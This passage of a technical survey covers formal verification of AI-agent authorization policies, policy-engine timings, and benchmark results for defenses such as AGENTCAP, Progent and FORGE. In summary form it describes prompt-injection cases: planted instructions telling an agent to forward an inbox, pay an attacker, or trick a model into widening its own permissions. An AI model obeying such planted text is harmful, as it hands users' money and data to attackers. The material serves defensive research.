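1. It translates the types. A whole number becomes a 64-bit number, an entity such as an order becomes a type with a text identifier, and a record becomes a group of named fields.
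2. It turns the request into unknowns. For a refund, these include the agent, the order, the amount in cents and the time.
3. It turns the stored data into unknown functions. One function gives the regions that contain an order, and another gives the order's attributes, such as the card that paid for it.
4. It translates each policy into a condition on these unknowns. It then combines the conditions as the engine would, requiring at least one satisfied permit and no satisfied forbid.

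The solver can assign any values to the unknown functions, so one formula covers every database that fits the schema. The formula uses 64-bit numbers because an overflow is one of the errors that can disable a forbid policy, and unlimited numbers would never overflow.

### Constraints for the entities a policy mentions

The solver can also choose data that could never occur. Suppose regions can contain other regions, and the sub-agent may refund orders in France as long as France is in the EU. Every such order is then also in the EU. But if `regions` is an arbitrary function, the solver can place an order in France and France in the EU without placing the order in the EU, and would then report a false counterexample.

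Two conditions rule out such data. No region may contain itself, and anything inside a region must also be inside every region that contains it. The obvious way to write the second condition uses the quantifier "for all":

for all *a* and *b*: if *b* ∈ regions(*a*), then regions(*b*) ⊆ regions(*a*)

Formulas with such quantifiers are undecidable in general. A solver cannot try every region, because nothing limits how many there are. It can insert particular regions until it reaches a contradiction, but if there is no contradiction, it may never stop. For example, a formula could also say that every region lies inside another one. No finite set of regions satisfies this without a cycle, so the solver could keep adding regions forever. Quantified formulas with unknown functions can describe every step of a Turing machine, so they are undecidable for the same reason as the leak question. According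 to Cutler and colleagues, the quantified version of their translation causes the solver to time out or return "unknown".

Their solution depends on the fact that a Cedar policy can examine only a few entities. The compiler collects every expression in the policies that stands for an entity, a set they call the footprint, and writes the two conditions for that set alone. In the French example, the constraints include:

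```
France is not in regions(France)
EU is not in regions(EU)
if France is in regions(order), then regions(France) ⊆ regions(order)
```

The last line removes the false counterexample, because the EU is in regions(France), so it must also be in regions(order). None of the constraints contains a quantifier, and the question becomes decidable.

### Testing the refund hand-off

The supervisor's and sub-agent's permits name different agents, so a direct comparison would fail immediately. The sub-agent's policy allows requests from the sub-agent, which the supervisor's policy does not cover. The shop should therefore leave the agent out of both policies and compare the rest:

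```
Child:   order = 4471
         and 0 < cents <= 5000   and time < 1410

Parent:  EU is in regions(order)
         and 0 < cents <= 50000  and time < 1800
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy the child's conditions but not the parent's, and it finds some. One possible counterexample is:

| Unknown | Value |
|---|---|
| order | 4471 |
| regions(4471) | empty |
| cents | 1 |
| time | 0 |

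The amount and the time satisfy both policies. The test fails because the child's policy does not require order 4471 to be in the EU. The shop's records do place it there, but the formula covers every possible database. Adding `resource in Region::"EU"` to the child's conditions fixes this. To break the parent's policy, the solver must now break at least one of its conditions, and it has four ways to try:

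- The order is outside the EU, which contradicts the child's new condition.
- The amount is zero or less, which contradicts 0 < cents.
- The amount is over 50,000 cents, which contradicts cents ≤ 5000.
- The time is 18:00 or later, which contradicts time < 1410.

All four fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the child's policy allows only actions that the parent's allows. This result will still hold if the shop's data change, unlike the result of comparing two Datalog policies on today's data.

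A ten-minute hand-off at 17:55 would make the child's last condition time < 1805, and the solver could return a one-cent refund on order 4471 at 18:00. From this counterexample, the author can see which limit to correct.

### The theorem and its proof in Lean

Let φ<sub>C</sub> and φ<sub>P</sub> be the formulas for the child's and parent's policies, and let *W* be the constraints on the footprint. With *r* for a request and *d* for the stored data, the theorem for containment is:

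*W* and φ<sub>C</sub> and not φ<sub>P</sub> is unsatisfiable ⟺ for all well-formed *r* and *d*, if *C* allows (*r*, *d*), then *P* allows (*r*, *d*)

Soundness, the left-to-right direction, means that if the solver finds no solution, the child cannot exceed the parent. Completeness, the other direction, means that every solution corresponds to a real violation, so there are no false alarms. "Well-formed" means that the data fit the schema, every entity that the policies or data refer to exists, and the hierarchy has no cycles. If the shop's software gives the engine an incomplete record, the theorem does not apply.

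In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved the theorem only on paper, and the Lean proof was unfinished. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that the Lean proof is finished for the whole language as of Cedar 4.4. It also covers the program that turns the solver's answer into a readable counterexample. Cedar's documentation lists soundness and completeness theorems for containment under the name `verifyImplies`.

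Torlak's first attempt, in the language Dafny, produced about 8,000 lines of fragile proof for only part of Cedar. The Lean version divides the main argument into two simpler claims. The first is that the translation agrees with Cedar's evaluator when there are no unknowns. The second is that filling in the unknowns before translating gives the same result as filling them in afterward. For example, translating `context.cents <= 5000` with the amount unknown and then setting it to 3,500 gives "true", and so does setting the amount first and then translating. Together the claims imply that the formula matches the evaluator on every request.

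Counterexamples needed a separate proof because a solver's answer defines the unknown functions for infinitely many entities and may contain a cycle among regions that no policy mentions. The program keeps the solver's choices for the footprint and removes every other entity from all regions, which leaves finite data without cycles. Torlak proved that the policies still decide the request the same way.

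The models took 158 hours to write, and the proofs took 505. Torlak then needed seven more hours to prove five practical analyses correct, including containment and equivalence. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several independent proof checkers that accept the Cedar files. However, the theorem assumes that the SMT solver is correct, and AWS's production service runs a Rust rewrite of the analyses, which AWS compares with the Lean original every day on random inputs.

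### When to run the comparison

Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on three example applications, modelled on a code host, a file-sharing service and a to-do list. They split each policy that listed several actions into one policy per action, then used the solver to check whether the old and new sets were equivalent. They also tested an incorrect version, in which the schema contained an extra action that only the old policies covered. They ran each test 50 times. Each time in the table is the median time to build the formulas plus the median time to solve them.

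| Application | Correct change | Incorrect change |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | 60.9 ms | 70.8 ms |
| File sharing | 45.3 ms | 54.5 ms |
| To-do list | 119.6 ms | 133.5 ms |

The reported average of 75.1 milliseconds matches the average for correct changes. Incorrect changes took longer, about 86 milliseconds on average, because the solver ran once for each action and they had one more action. These times are for whole sets of policies, and equivalence requires containment in both directions, so comparing two short refund policies may be faster.

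Torlak later tested the tool on eight applications, using a laptop. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. A complete analysis takes longer because it compares many pairs of policies. The largest application needed 448 queries, which took seven seconds. The tool found six possible mistakes, such as redundant policies, in three of the applications.

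These comparisons are fast enough to run at each hand-off but not at each call. At 75 milliseconds per comparison, a task with three hand-offs and 100 calls would need 0.2 seconds to compare policies at every hand-off, or 7.5 seconds to do so at every call. Repeating the comparison at each call is also unnecessary, because one successful comparison covers every request. The shop needs to compare again only when someone changes a policy or the schema. For example, if it lowers the supervisor's limit to $40, the sub-agent's $50 policy would exceed that limit.

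The example policies came from ordinary applications, but a hijacked supervisor could write a policy that is deliberately hard to analyze, since comparing Boolean conditions can take exponential time. The comparison therefore needs a time limit, and the shop's software should refuse the hand-off if the solver has not finished within that limit.

### Testing the engine against its model

A correct comparison is useful only if the engine decides requests as the language's definition requires. AWS wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved, for example, that a satisfied forbid policy always leads to a denial. It also proved that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error. AWS reports that this proof alone took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days.

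The proofs cover the Lean model of Cedar, but users run a separate program written in Rust. Its evaluator and authorizer have 13,664 lines, compared with 897 in the Lean model. AWS uses differential testing to check that the two programs agree. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, both programs decide each request, and any disagreement reveals a bug. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (Hietala, 2023) reports about 100 million tests in six hours each night, when the model was still written in Dafny. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

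By 2024 the tests had found nearly two dozen bugs. Hietala's examples, drawn from the whole development process, include a parser that dropped some escape sequences from text and several differences in how the model and a Rust library read IP addresses. Bugs like these could make a correct policy match the wrong requests. Random tests can still miss a bug that only very unusual inputs trigger.

### Policies that allow too little

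A policy that allows nothing is contained in every other policy, so a containment test would approve it even though the sub-agent couldn't do its job. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's static analyzer for AGENTCAP checks whether a policy allows too much or too little. It determines which pairs of capabilities an agent may hold at the same time, and whether any permitted pair combines sensitive data with outside communication. The policy's author also lists the legitimate workflows, and the analyzer checks that an agent could obtain all the capabilities each one needs.

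In the customer-service policy with the unusable deletion rule, the analyzer classified six of the 28 pairs as prohibited and found no route for leaking data. A banking policy had a similar mistake. After it was corrected, the analyzer classified nine of the 55 pairs as prohibited and confirmed that all six workflows were possible. The analyzer also reports the largest set of capabilities an agent may hold together. Finding this set is hard in general, but 11 capabilities have only 2,048 subsets to check.

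The analyzer checks capabilities but not the values in a call, so it could not distinguish a $50 limit from a $500 one. In their experiments, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that some attacks succeeded because the policy did not protect the argument the attacker changed. They suggest extending the analyzer to flag such gaps.

### Policies that change during a task

An agent may not know at the start which permissions it will need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver compares each proposal with the current policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one.

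In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
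4. A planted instruction in one of the messages asks the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. If it deceives the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion.

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if an attacker controls every proposal, but whoever approves expansions must still tell the legitimate request in step 2 from the malicious one in step 4, and both come from emails. In their tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a person would not have to review many.

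In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore had no effect on the results, which measure how well the model writes policies. No attacks succeeded in a separate test with manual review, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious recipient.

### Policies that differ from the author's intention

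A proof about a policy covers only the policy as written. Neither refund permit restricts the card, so without the separate card policy the solver would correctly prove that the sub-agent stays within the supervisor's authority, even though the sub-agent and the supervisor could both send money to an attacker. Tether's proofs about its example policy have the same limit. This matters more when a language model translates the rules from plain language, because the person who wrote them may be unable to read the translation.

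AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a translation service that combines a model with automated checks. The model writes Cedar policies, the validator checks them against a schema built from the tools' descriptions, and a solver looks for logical errors. The results guide corrections. AWS gives these examples of what the solver can find:

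| Problem | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible condition | the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum | the policy never allows a refund |
| Condition that is always true | the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100 | the policy allows every discount |
| Conflict | one policy permits Gold customers' refunds under $100, and another forbids those under $500 | the permit has no effect |
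| Unexpected change | a ban on discounts for limited editions now applies only above 200 units | an order for 73 units can now get a discount |

According to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*, the service returns one or more versions of the policy with its findings and keeps them for a week so someone can review them.

These checks would not catch the earlier mistake of writing `amount < 500` for "$500 or less". That policy allows some requests, denies others and conflicts with nothing. The solver can detect the error only by comparing the policy with a correct statement of the requirement.

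*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with Text2NGAC, a system that translates rules into graphs of permissions. The experimenters put errors into correct graphs, and five general structural tests, such as whether any rule appeared twice, caught only 9.2% of the errors. Such an error might give a user a patient's whole record when the original sentence allowed only the medical identifier. A solver is more powerful than those tests, but it would also accept this rule unless it had the intended rule to compare it with.

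*AutoCedar* (2026) divides the requirements into small statements that a person can review, then uses a solver to check the finished policy against them. In 178 of 200 cases, the result was equivalent to an independently prepared correct policy, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly. *RAISE* (2026) also divides requirements into small properties that a solver can check, but a language model chooses what relation each check should test. If the model misreads a requirement when preparing a check, a policy based on the same misreading can pass.

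AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the company has since extended its translation service to Dogwood. Cedar's analysis can't handle temporal conditions, so catching a mistranslated time window or refund count requires some other check.

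## Laboratory timings of policy engines and tokens

Published times for a single authorization decision range from about 5 microseconds to more than 50 milliseconds, a factor of about 10,000. Some tests time only the evaluation of rules and data already in memory, while others also include fetching records, signing documents or handling a web request. These differences explain more of the gap than the policy languages do.

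### Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego on the three applications from their solver tests. For each size of application, they generated 200 random sets of data, and each engine decided 500 random requests per set, or 100,000 in total. All policies and data were in memory. The times cover only the decision, not loading the data, parsing the policies or handling HTTP. They also checked that all three engines gave the same answers, which guards against a fast but wrong translation of the rules.

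In the file-sharing test, users belong to groups, documents sit in folders, and permission to view a folder covers everything inside it. These are the times in microseconds with 5 and with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders:

| Engine | Median with 5 | Median with 50 | p99 with 5 | p99 with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 | 3,012 |
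| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 | 1,933 |

The larger test had roughly 100 times as many connections, because the generator created a fixed share of all possible ones. Cedar barely slowed down, while Rego's median rose ninefold. OpenFGA's median rose by a factor of only 2.5, but its p99 rose more than tenfold and exceeded Rego's. On the code host, Cedar's median stayed around 11 microseconds, while OpenFGA's rose from 235 to 746 microseconds. Averaged over all sizes, Cedar's median was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA's and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's, depending on the application.

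Several of the experimenters' choices favored Cedar, which most of them had worked on. They ran OpenFGA with its in-memory store, although its developers had told them that this store is mainly for debugging and nobody has optimized it. OpenFGA normally keeps its connections in a database, but using one would have been even less fair, since the other two engines had all their data in memory. In the code-host test, the Cedar version also allowed each repository only one owner, while OpenFGA's original allows several.

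The comparison is least fair to Rego. The Rego policy searched the graph of groups during every check, while Cedar only looked up memberships in a list prepared beforehand, and the timings excluded preparing that list. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better when its memberships are also prepared in advance, but they object that this moves part of the authorization logic out of the policy. They give no times for the faster version.

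Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance*, a guide in the engine's current documentation, describes how to write such a version. The application would store a complete list of each group's members in OPA, which could then test membership with one lookup, however large the group. The 2024 policies instead relied on groups sent with each request. The guide also says that an ordinary web service might allow about 1 millisecond for an authorization decision. All three medians in the file-sharing test meet that limit, but the p99s of OpenFGA and Rego exceed it with 50 entities of each kind.

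### Newer tests and larger sets of policies

The 2024 comparison used Cedar 3.0.1 and version 0.61 of Rego's engine, and both have newer releases now. Later tests included some of the same engines but did not repeat the comparison.

Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes 27 tests for Rego, Cedar, OpenFGA and Teleport's own engine. The security firm Doyensec built the tests with funding from Teleport. Each test gives a pass or a fail rather than a time, though some have a time limit. One checks whether regular expressions slow an engine down. Rego, OpenFGA and Teleport's engine failed it. The test did not apply to Cedar, which does not support regular expressions.

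Three other tests checked whether set operations scale predictably, using 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sets. Cedar passed all three, while OpenFGA passed only the smallest. Rego failed only the smallest, which slow scaling cannot explain. Teleport discourages readers from using the results to compare engines, partly because nobody tuned the engines or their containers.

The number of policies can matter more than the choice of engine. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) tests an engine for business agents that reads its policies one after another until it finds the one that applies. The test put that policy last, so the engine had to read them all. The median check took 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies, 0.4 with 100, 3.1 with 1,000 and 17.2 with 5,000, which is 3 to 6 microseconds per policy. With 5,000 policies, the p95 (the time within which 95% of checks finish) was 108 milliseconds,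 but the test made only 100 requests at each size, so this figure depends on about the five slowest.

At that rate, the engine would need about 34 milliseconds per check if the shop had 10,000 sub-agents with a permit each. Cedar's slicing avoids such a scan. To time slicing, Cutler and colleagues rewrote individual permissions as separate policies and created one for 5% of all possible pairs of principal and resource. Slicing made Cedar 10 to 18 times faster on average. Compared with their usual version, which has only a few policies and keeps the permissions in the data, the sliced version was 18% faster on the code host but took almost twice as long on the file-sharing service.

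OPA has a similar remedy. It indexes rules by the values they test, so it can skip those that cannot apply. According to the Open Policy Agent guide, looking up a path takes no longer among ten thousand permitted prefixes than among ten. The index covers only the kinds of condition listed in the guide. A rule that uses other conditions still works, but OPA may have to evaluate it on every request.

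*ARACDE* (2026) reports a newer test of Cedar, in a system called ARCADE. When a MySQL or PostgreSQL database would refuse a query under its own permissions, ARCADE has a Cedar service decide whether to allow it. In the tests, the database and the service ran on the same machine and communicated over HTTPS. The check added about 0.06 milliseconds to a MySQL query. For example, the median time to read data rose from 1.38 to 1.44 milliseconds. None of the increases was statistically significant.

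ARCADE's result is weak evidence of Cedar's own speed, because the database caches earlier answers and most of the test queries probably never reached Cedar. The slowdown from ARCADE was clearer under load. With 16 threads sending queries at once, throughput fell 15.6%, from 26,629 queries a second without ARCADE to 22,467 with it.

### Tokens and monitors for agents

Checking a signature takes longer than evaluating a short policy. Over 10,000 repetitions, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured median times for AGENTCAP of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one and 151.4 to verify a three-level delegation chain. Issuing a token involves seven policy checks and a digital signature. One of these checks, for forbidden combinations, took only 0.6 microseconds, so cryptography and encoding probably account for most of the issuing time. Issuing and verifying a new token for a call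 takes about 147 microseconds in total.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao conclude from these medians that every step they measured takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. But half of all checks take longer than the median, and their paper includes no p99 to show how much longer. It also doesn't specify the hardware.

Prakash reports AIP's times on an Apple M3 Max. Verifying a simple signed token took 0.049 milliseconds on average in Rust and 0.189 in Python, with p99s of 0.059 and 0.231. For tokens with delegation blocks, each hand-off added about 0.11 milliseconds in Rust and 0.07 in Python. With five hand-offs, verification took 0.745 milliseconds in Rust and 0.447 in Python. Rust was slower here because its Biscuit library evaluates the token's Datalog more thoroughly.

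These tests repeated the same operation 100 or 1,000 times in a row. Prakash also ran AIP ten times with two agents using a live model, where one agent handed a task to the other. Verification took 1.455 milliseconds on average and 0.65 in the fastest run, compared with averages of 0.18 milliseconds in Python and 0.29 in Rust for the repeated tests with one hand-off.

Prakash doesn't explain the difference. One likely cause is that other programs displace recently used code and data from the processor's fast memory while the agent waits a second or more for its model. Agents usually wait like this between calls, so the slower figure may be closer to the timing in real use.

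Palumbo and colleagues timed FORGE while agents handled airline customer-service tasks. With 32 agents running at once, the median delay at the monitor was 0.19 milliseconds, including time spent in the queue, waiting for the event graph to be up to date and evaluating the Datalog rules. Measured from the agent's own Python code, the median was 0.72 milliseconds. About three quarters of that delay therefore arose outside the monitor, from the wrappers around the agent's functions, message transport and Python threads waiting for each other.

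FORGE also decided about 24,000 requests a second in a separate test. The test replayed 998 recorded requests repeatedly against a finished graph, so the monitor never had to add new events or wait for them. This rate measures capacity rather than the delay of each request, which also depends on how many requests are in progress at once. If there were 32, for example, each would have taken 1.3 milliseconds on average.

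Neither result applies to rules that call a language model, such as FORGE's rule against revealing a medical appointment. Uchibeke estimates that one screening call to a model takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

### Fetching current records

The engine needs up-to-date records to apply a rule about revoked permissions, and fetching them can take far longer than evaluating the rule. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) measured this delay in a dataspace, a network in which organizations exchange data under machine-readable agreements. Before each tool call, a program fetched the agreement and its revocation status, then checked that the agreement existed, was still in force, permitted the use and had not passed its end date.

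Each check took a median of 19.25 milliseconds, with a 95th percentile of 51.67 milliseconds, when each service ran in its own container. The two lookups had medians of 6.92 and 6.70 milliseconds, together about 70% of the median check time. The checks added a second to a plan of 50 tool calls.

A cache removes almost all of this cost but delays revocation. When the program reused each answer for five seconds, the checks added only 2 milliseconds to the 50 calls. The experimenters then revoked an agreement while the program was running:

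| Method | First denial after revocation | Actions still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch both records every time | 34 ms | 0 |
| Reuse answers for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 99 |
| Reuse answers for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 591 |
| Fetch only the agreement | none within 30 seconds | 439 |

The last method saves one lookup, but the software records revocations in a separate register, so the program never detected the revocation. The results illustrate Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on remembered answers. At this rate, a hijacked agent could make 99 refunds after the shop revoked its authority.

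ARCADE's cached answers expire after a time limit, and the Cedar service also tells every connected database to clear them when someone changes a policy. It cancels the change if any database fails to confirm, which prevents databases from using answers based on an old policy. But one unreachable database can then block an urgent change, such as a new policy that stops a hijacked agent. Operators can let the change go ahead anyway, but the unreachable database may then use old answers for a limited time.

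### Where OAP's 53 milliseconds go

OAP only compares a few values with limits and lists, yet it is by far the slowest of these systems. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests to the company's cloud service, with a p95 of 63 and a p99 of 76. Three variants of the request gave almost the same results. Shaw measured medians in the same range on a laptop.

Uchibeke divides the time into four steps. The last column of this table gives times for similar work in other tests:

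| Step | OAP | Similar work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the agent's passport | 20 ms | about 14 ms for the two dataspace lookups |
| Evaluate the rules | 15 ms | 0.005 ms for a Cedar decision |
| Sign the decision | 10 ms | 0.018 ms to create a signed AIP token in Rust, 0.086 ms in Python |
| Process the HTTP request | about 8 ms | 0.30 ms for a complete HTTP call on one machine |

The lookup is only slightly slower than in the dataspace test. Rule evaluation and signing together take 25 milliseconds in OAP and less than 0.1 milliseconds in the other systems. The number of rules can't explain the difference, since a typical policy pack has only a few. These two steps may include waiting, for example while the service loads the policy pack or the signing key, but Uchibeke doesn't explain them further. The breakdown is also only approximate, because the four times add up to exactly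 the total of 53 milliseconds, although some steps are supposed to run in parallel, which should make the sum larger than the total.

The check was slower when it ran on the agent's own computer, with a median of 174 milliseconds and a p99 of 358. Uchibeke attributes this to the overhead of a separate Python process. A local check can be much faster if the engine is already running. In AIP's tests, creating and verifying a simple token added 0.22 milliseconds to an HTTP call on one machine, although the call's p99 rose from 0.40 to 0.82.

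The 53 milliseconds do not include network travel time to and from OAP's server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a service 1,000 kilometers away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every check. The ARCADE and AIP tests avoided this delay by running everything on one machine.

These timings include only part of the logging. OAP signs the record of each decision before it answers but stores it afterwards, which takes about 9 milliseconds. If the service crashed after answering but before storing the record, a refund could go through without leaving a record. Storing the record before answering would prevent this but raise the median to about 62 milliseconds. AGENTCAP also creates an audit record with each decision, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report no time for storing it.

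### What each time includes

The times below are medians, except that AIP's is an average and ARCADE's is the approximate increase per query.

| Measurement | Time | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, file sharing with 50 of each entity | 0.005 ms | rule evaluation | loading data, listing each entity's groups, signatures, network, logging |
| OpenFGA, same test | 0.219 ms | search through connections in memory | database, signatures, network, logging |
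| Rego, same test | 0.676 ms | rule evaluation, search through groups | loading data, signatures, network, logging |
| UPA with 1,000 policies | 3.1 ms | reading every policy | everything outside the engine, such as the network |
| AGENTCAP, issuing a token | 0.067 ms | seven policy checks, signing | network, storing the audit record |
| AGENTCAP, verifying a three-level chain | 0.151 ms | signatures, limits and revocation at each level | network |
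| AIP, verifying a simple token in Rust | 0.049 ms | signature check | fetching the signer's public key, network |
| FORGE at the monitor | 0.19 ms | queue, waiting for the graph, rule evaluation | wrappers, message transport |
| FORGE at the agent | 0.72 ms | all of the above, wrappers, message transport | running the model and the tool |
| ARCADE, MySQL query | 0.06 ms | cache lookups, any calls to Cedar on the same machine | long-distance network |
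| Dataspace check | 19.25 ms | two lookups, rule evaluation | long-distance network |
| OAP cloud service | 53 ms | passport lookup, rule evaluation, signing, HTTP processing | network journey, storing the log record |

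## Experiments with working agents

A check that takes less than a millisecond can still make an agent fail its task if it denies a call the task needs. Timing single decisions cannot detect such failures, so researchers also run whole tasks with and without an authorization layer. They compare how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent finishes and how long the runs take.

### What the benchmarks measure

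Most of these experiments use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office with email and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker may have planted text in the data the agent reads, such as an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark combines every task with every attack goal for the same setting, which gave 629 attack cases in the first version and 949 in the version that later experiments used.

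AgentDojo has three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Ordinary code determines each result by checking the agent's answer and the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They describe the earlier benchmark *InjecAgent* (2024) as a simpler, single-step test in which the model receives one planted piece of data as if a tool had returned it.

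A third benchmark, tau2-Bench, has no planted attacks. A language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent must follow hundreds of lines of company rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent can break a rule and still get full marks. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of them got full marks.

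These scores leave out time, which experimenters record separately.

### AGENTCAP and Progent on AgentDojo

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote an AGENTCAP policy for each AgentDojo setting from the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and froze it before the tests. The policy lists the purposes for which the agent may use each tool. It also marks the arguments an attacker would want to change, such as the recipient of a payment. AGENTCAP records where values come from and denies a call if the value of a marked argument appears only in untrusted text, such as the description of an incoming bank transfer. If the value also appears in the user's request, the call can go ahead.

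They tested the policies with two models, and did the same for InjecAgent with its 1,054 attack cases:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AGENTCAP | Utility under attack, without and with | Change in benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | −3.9 points |
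| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | −2.0 points |

On AgentDojo, the losses in benign utility amount to three and seven of the 97 tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so chance may explain part of these losses. When Palumbo and colleagues ran an unprotected GPT-4o agent through the same tasks five times, benign utility had a standard deviation of two points. The fall in attack success is far larger, and chance cannot explain it.

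Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some only had to get the agent to make a particular statement in its reply, and AGENTCAP checks calls but not text. Others changed an argument the policy had not marked, and the rest planted a value in a field the policy had not labeled as untrusted. A better engine would not have stopped the last two kinds, because AGENTCAP applied the policy correctly.

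In Shi and colleagues' own AgentDojo test with GPT-4o, Progent's model-written policies reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the tasks completed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao got a less favorable result when they reran Progent. Its attack success rate was similar to AGENTCAP's, but it completed fewer tasks, both without an attack (68.0% versus 78.4%) and under attack (59.6% versus 74.9%). The generated policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

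One known difference between the two tests of Progent is that its released version disables two of the travel attacks, which the second test restored. Each attack is run on 20 travel tasks, so the two make up 40 of the 949 cases, or 4.2%, which is about the gap between the two attack rates. The gap in completed tasks has no such simple explanation. In each test, the experimenters' own system did best.

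*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent may loosen its own policy when a tool's result contains an attack. Shi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded slightly more often when they automatically approved every loosening of the policy than when they denied every one.

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Without a defense, 45.6% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in the AGENTCAP study, 39.9% in the Progent study and 25.2% in the FORGE study. The version of the model and the wording of the attack can both change this rate, so the useful comparison is between conditions in the same study.

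### Denials that correct the agent

On tau2-Bench, enforcing the rules helped agents complete more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's airline and retail rules into Datalog for FORGE. They tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, running each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times. The agents received the written rules both with and without enforcement, so the comparison measures what enforcement adds to instructions.

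Average success in the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE. GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. In the retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

Blocking calls improved the results because many of the blocked calls were mistakes. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE denied, 42 were cancellations that did not meet the airline's conditions, and 22 would have added bags the customer had not asked for. Guided by FORGE's explanations, agents still succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline runs that included a denial.

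Palumbo and colleagues also compared the same combinations of task and model with and without FORGE. In the 33 airline combinations where FORGE denied at least one call, the success rate rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the other 117, the rate was 84.8% either way.

In one case study, a coding agent wrote a search function that would have let visitors run their own database commands, then tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked the release because the agent had not run a security scan. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw, and fixed the code before publishing it.

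### Two policies on the same engine

FORGE's results on AgentDojo depend heavily on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on the same engine, with the same GPT-4o agent and the same attacks. Both policies use FORGE's event graph to track untrusted text, but they check different things.

The first policy comes from FIDES, an earlier system for controlling information flow. Once the agent has read untrusted text, it denies every consequential call, such as a payment or an email. The second is the finer policy, which the researchers call a provenance policy. It checks each argument's source and also requires the user to have asked for that kind of action.

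Suppose a user asks the agent to read a supplier's web page and email a summary to a colleague, whose address is in the request. The FIDES policy denies the email because the agent has read the page, while the provenance policy allows it because the address came from the user. If the agent follows a planted instruction to email a copy to a stranger, both policies deny that call.

In all the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defense included in AgentDojo. Another AgentDojo defense, the tool filter, has a language model choose the permitted tools before the agent starts.

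| Additional defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The two FORGE policies are about equally secure, but the agent completes almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. Both run on the same engine, so the difference comes from the precision of the rules.

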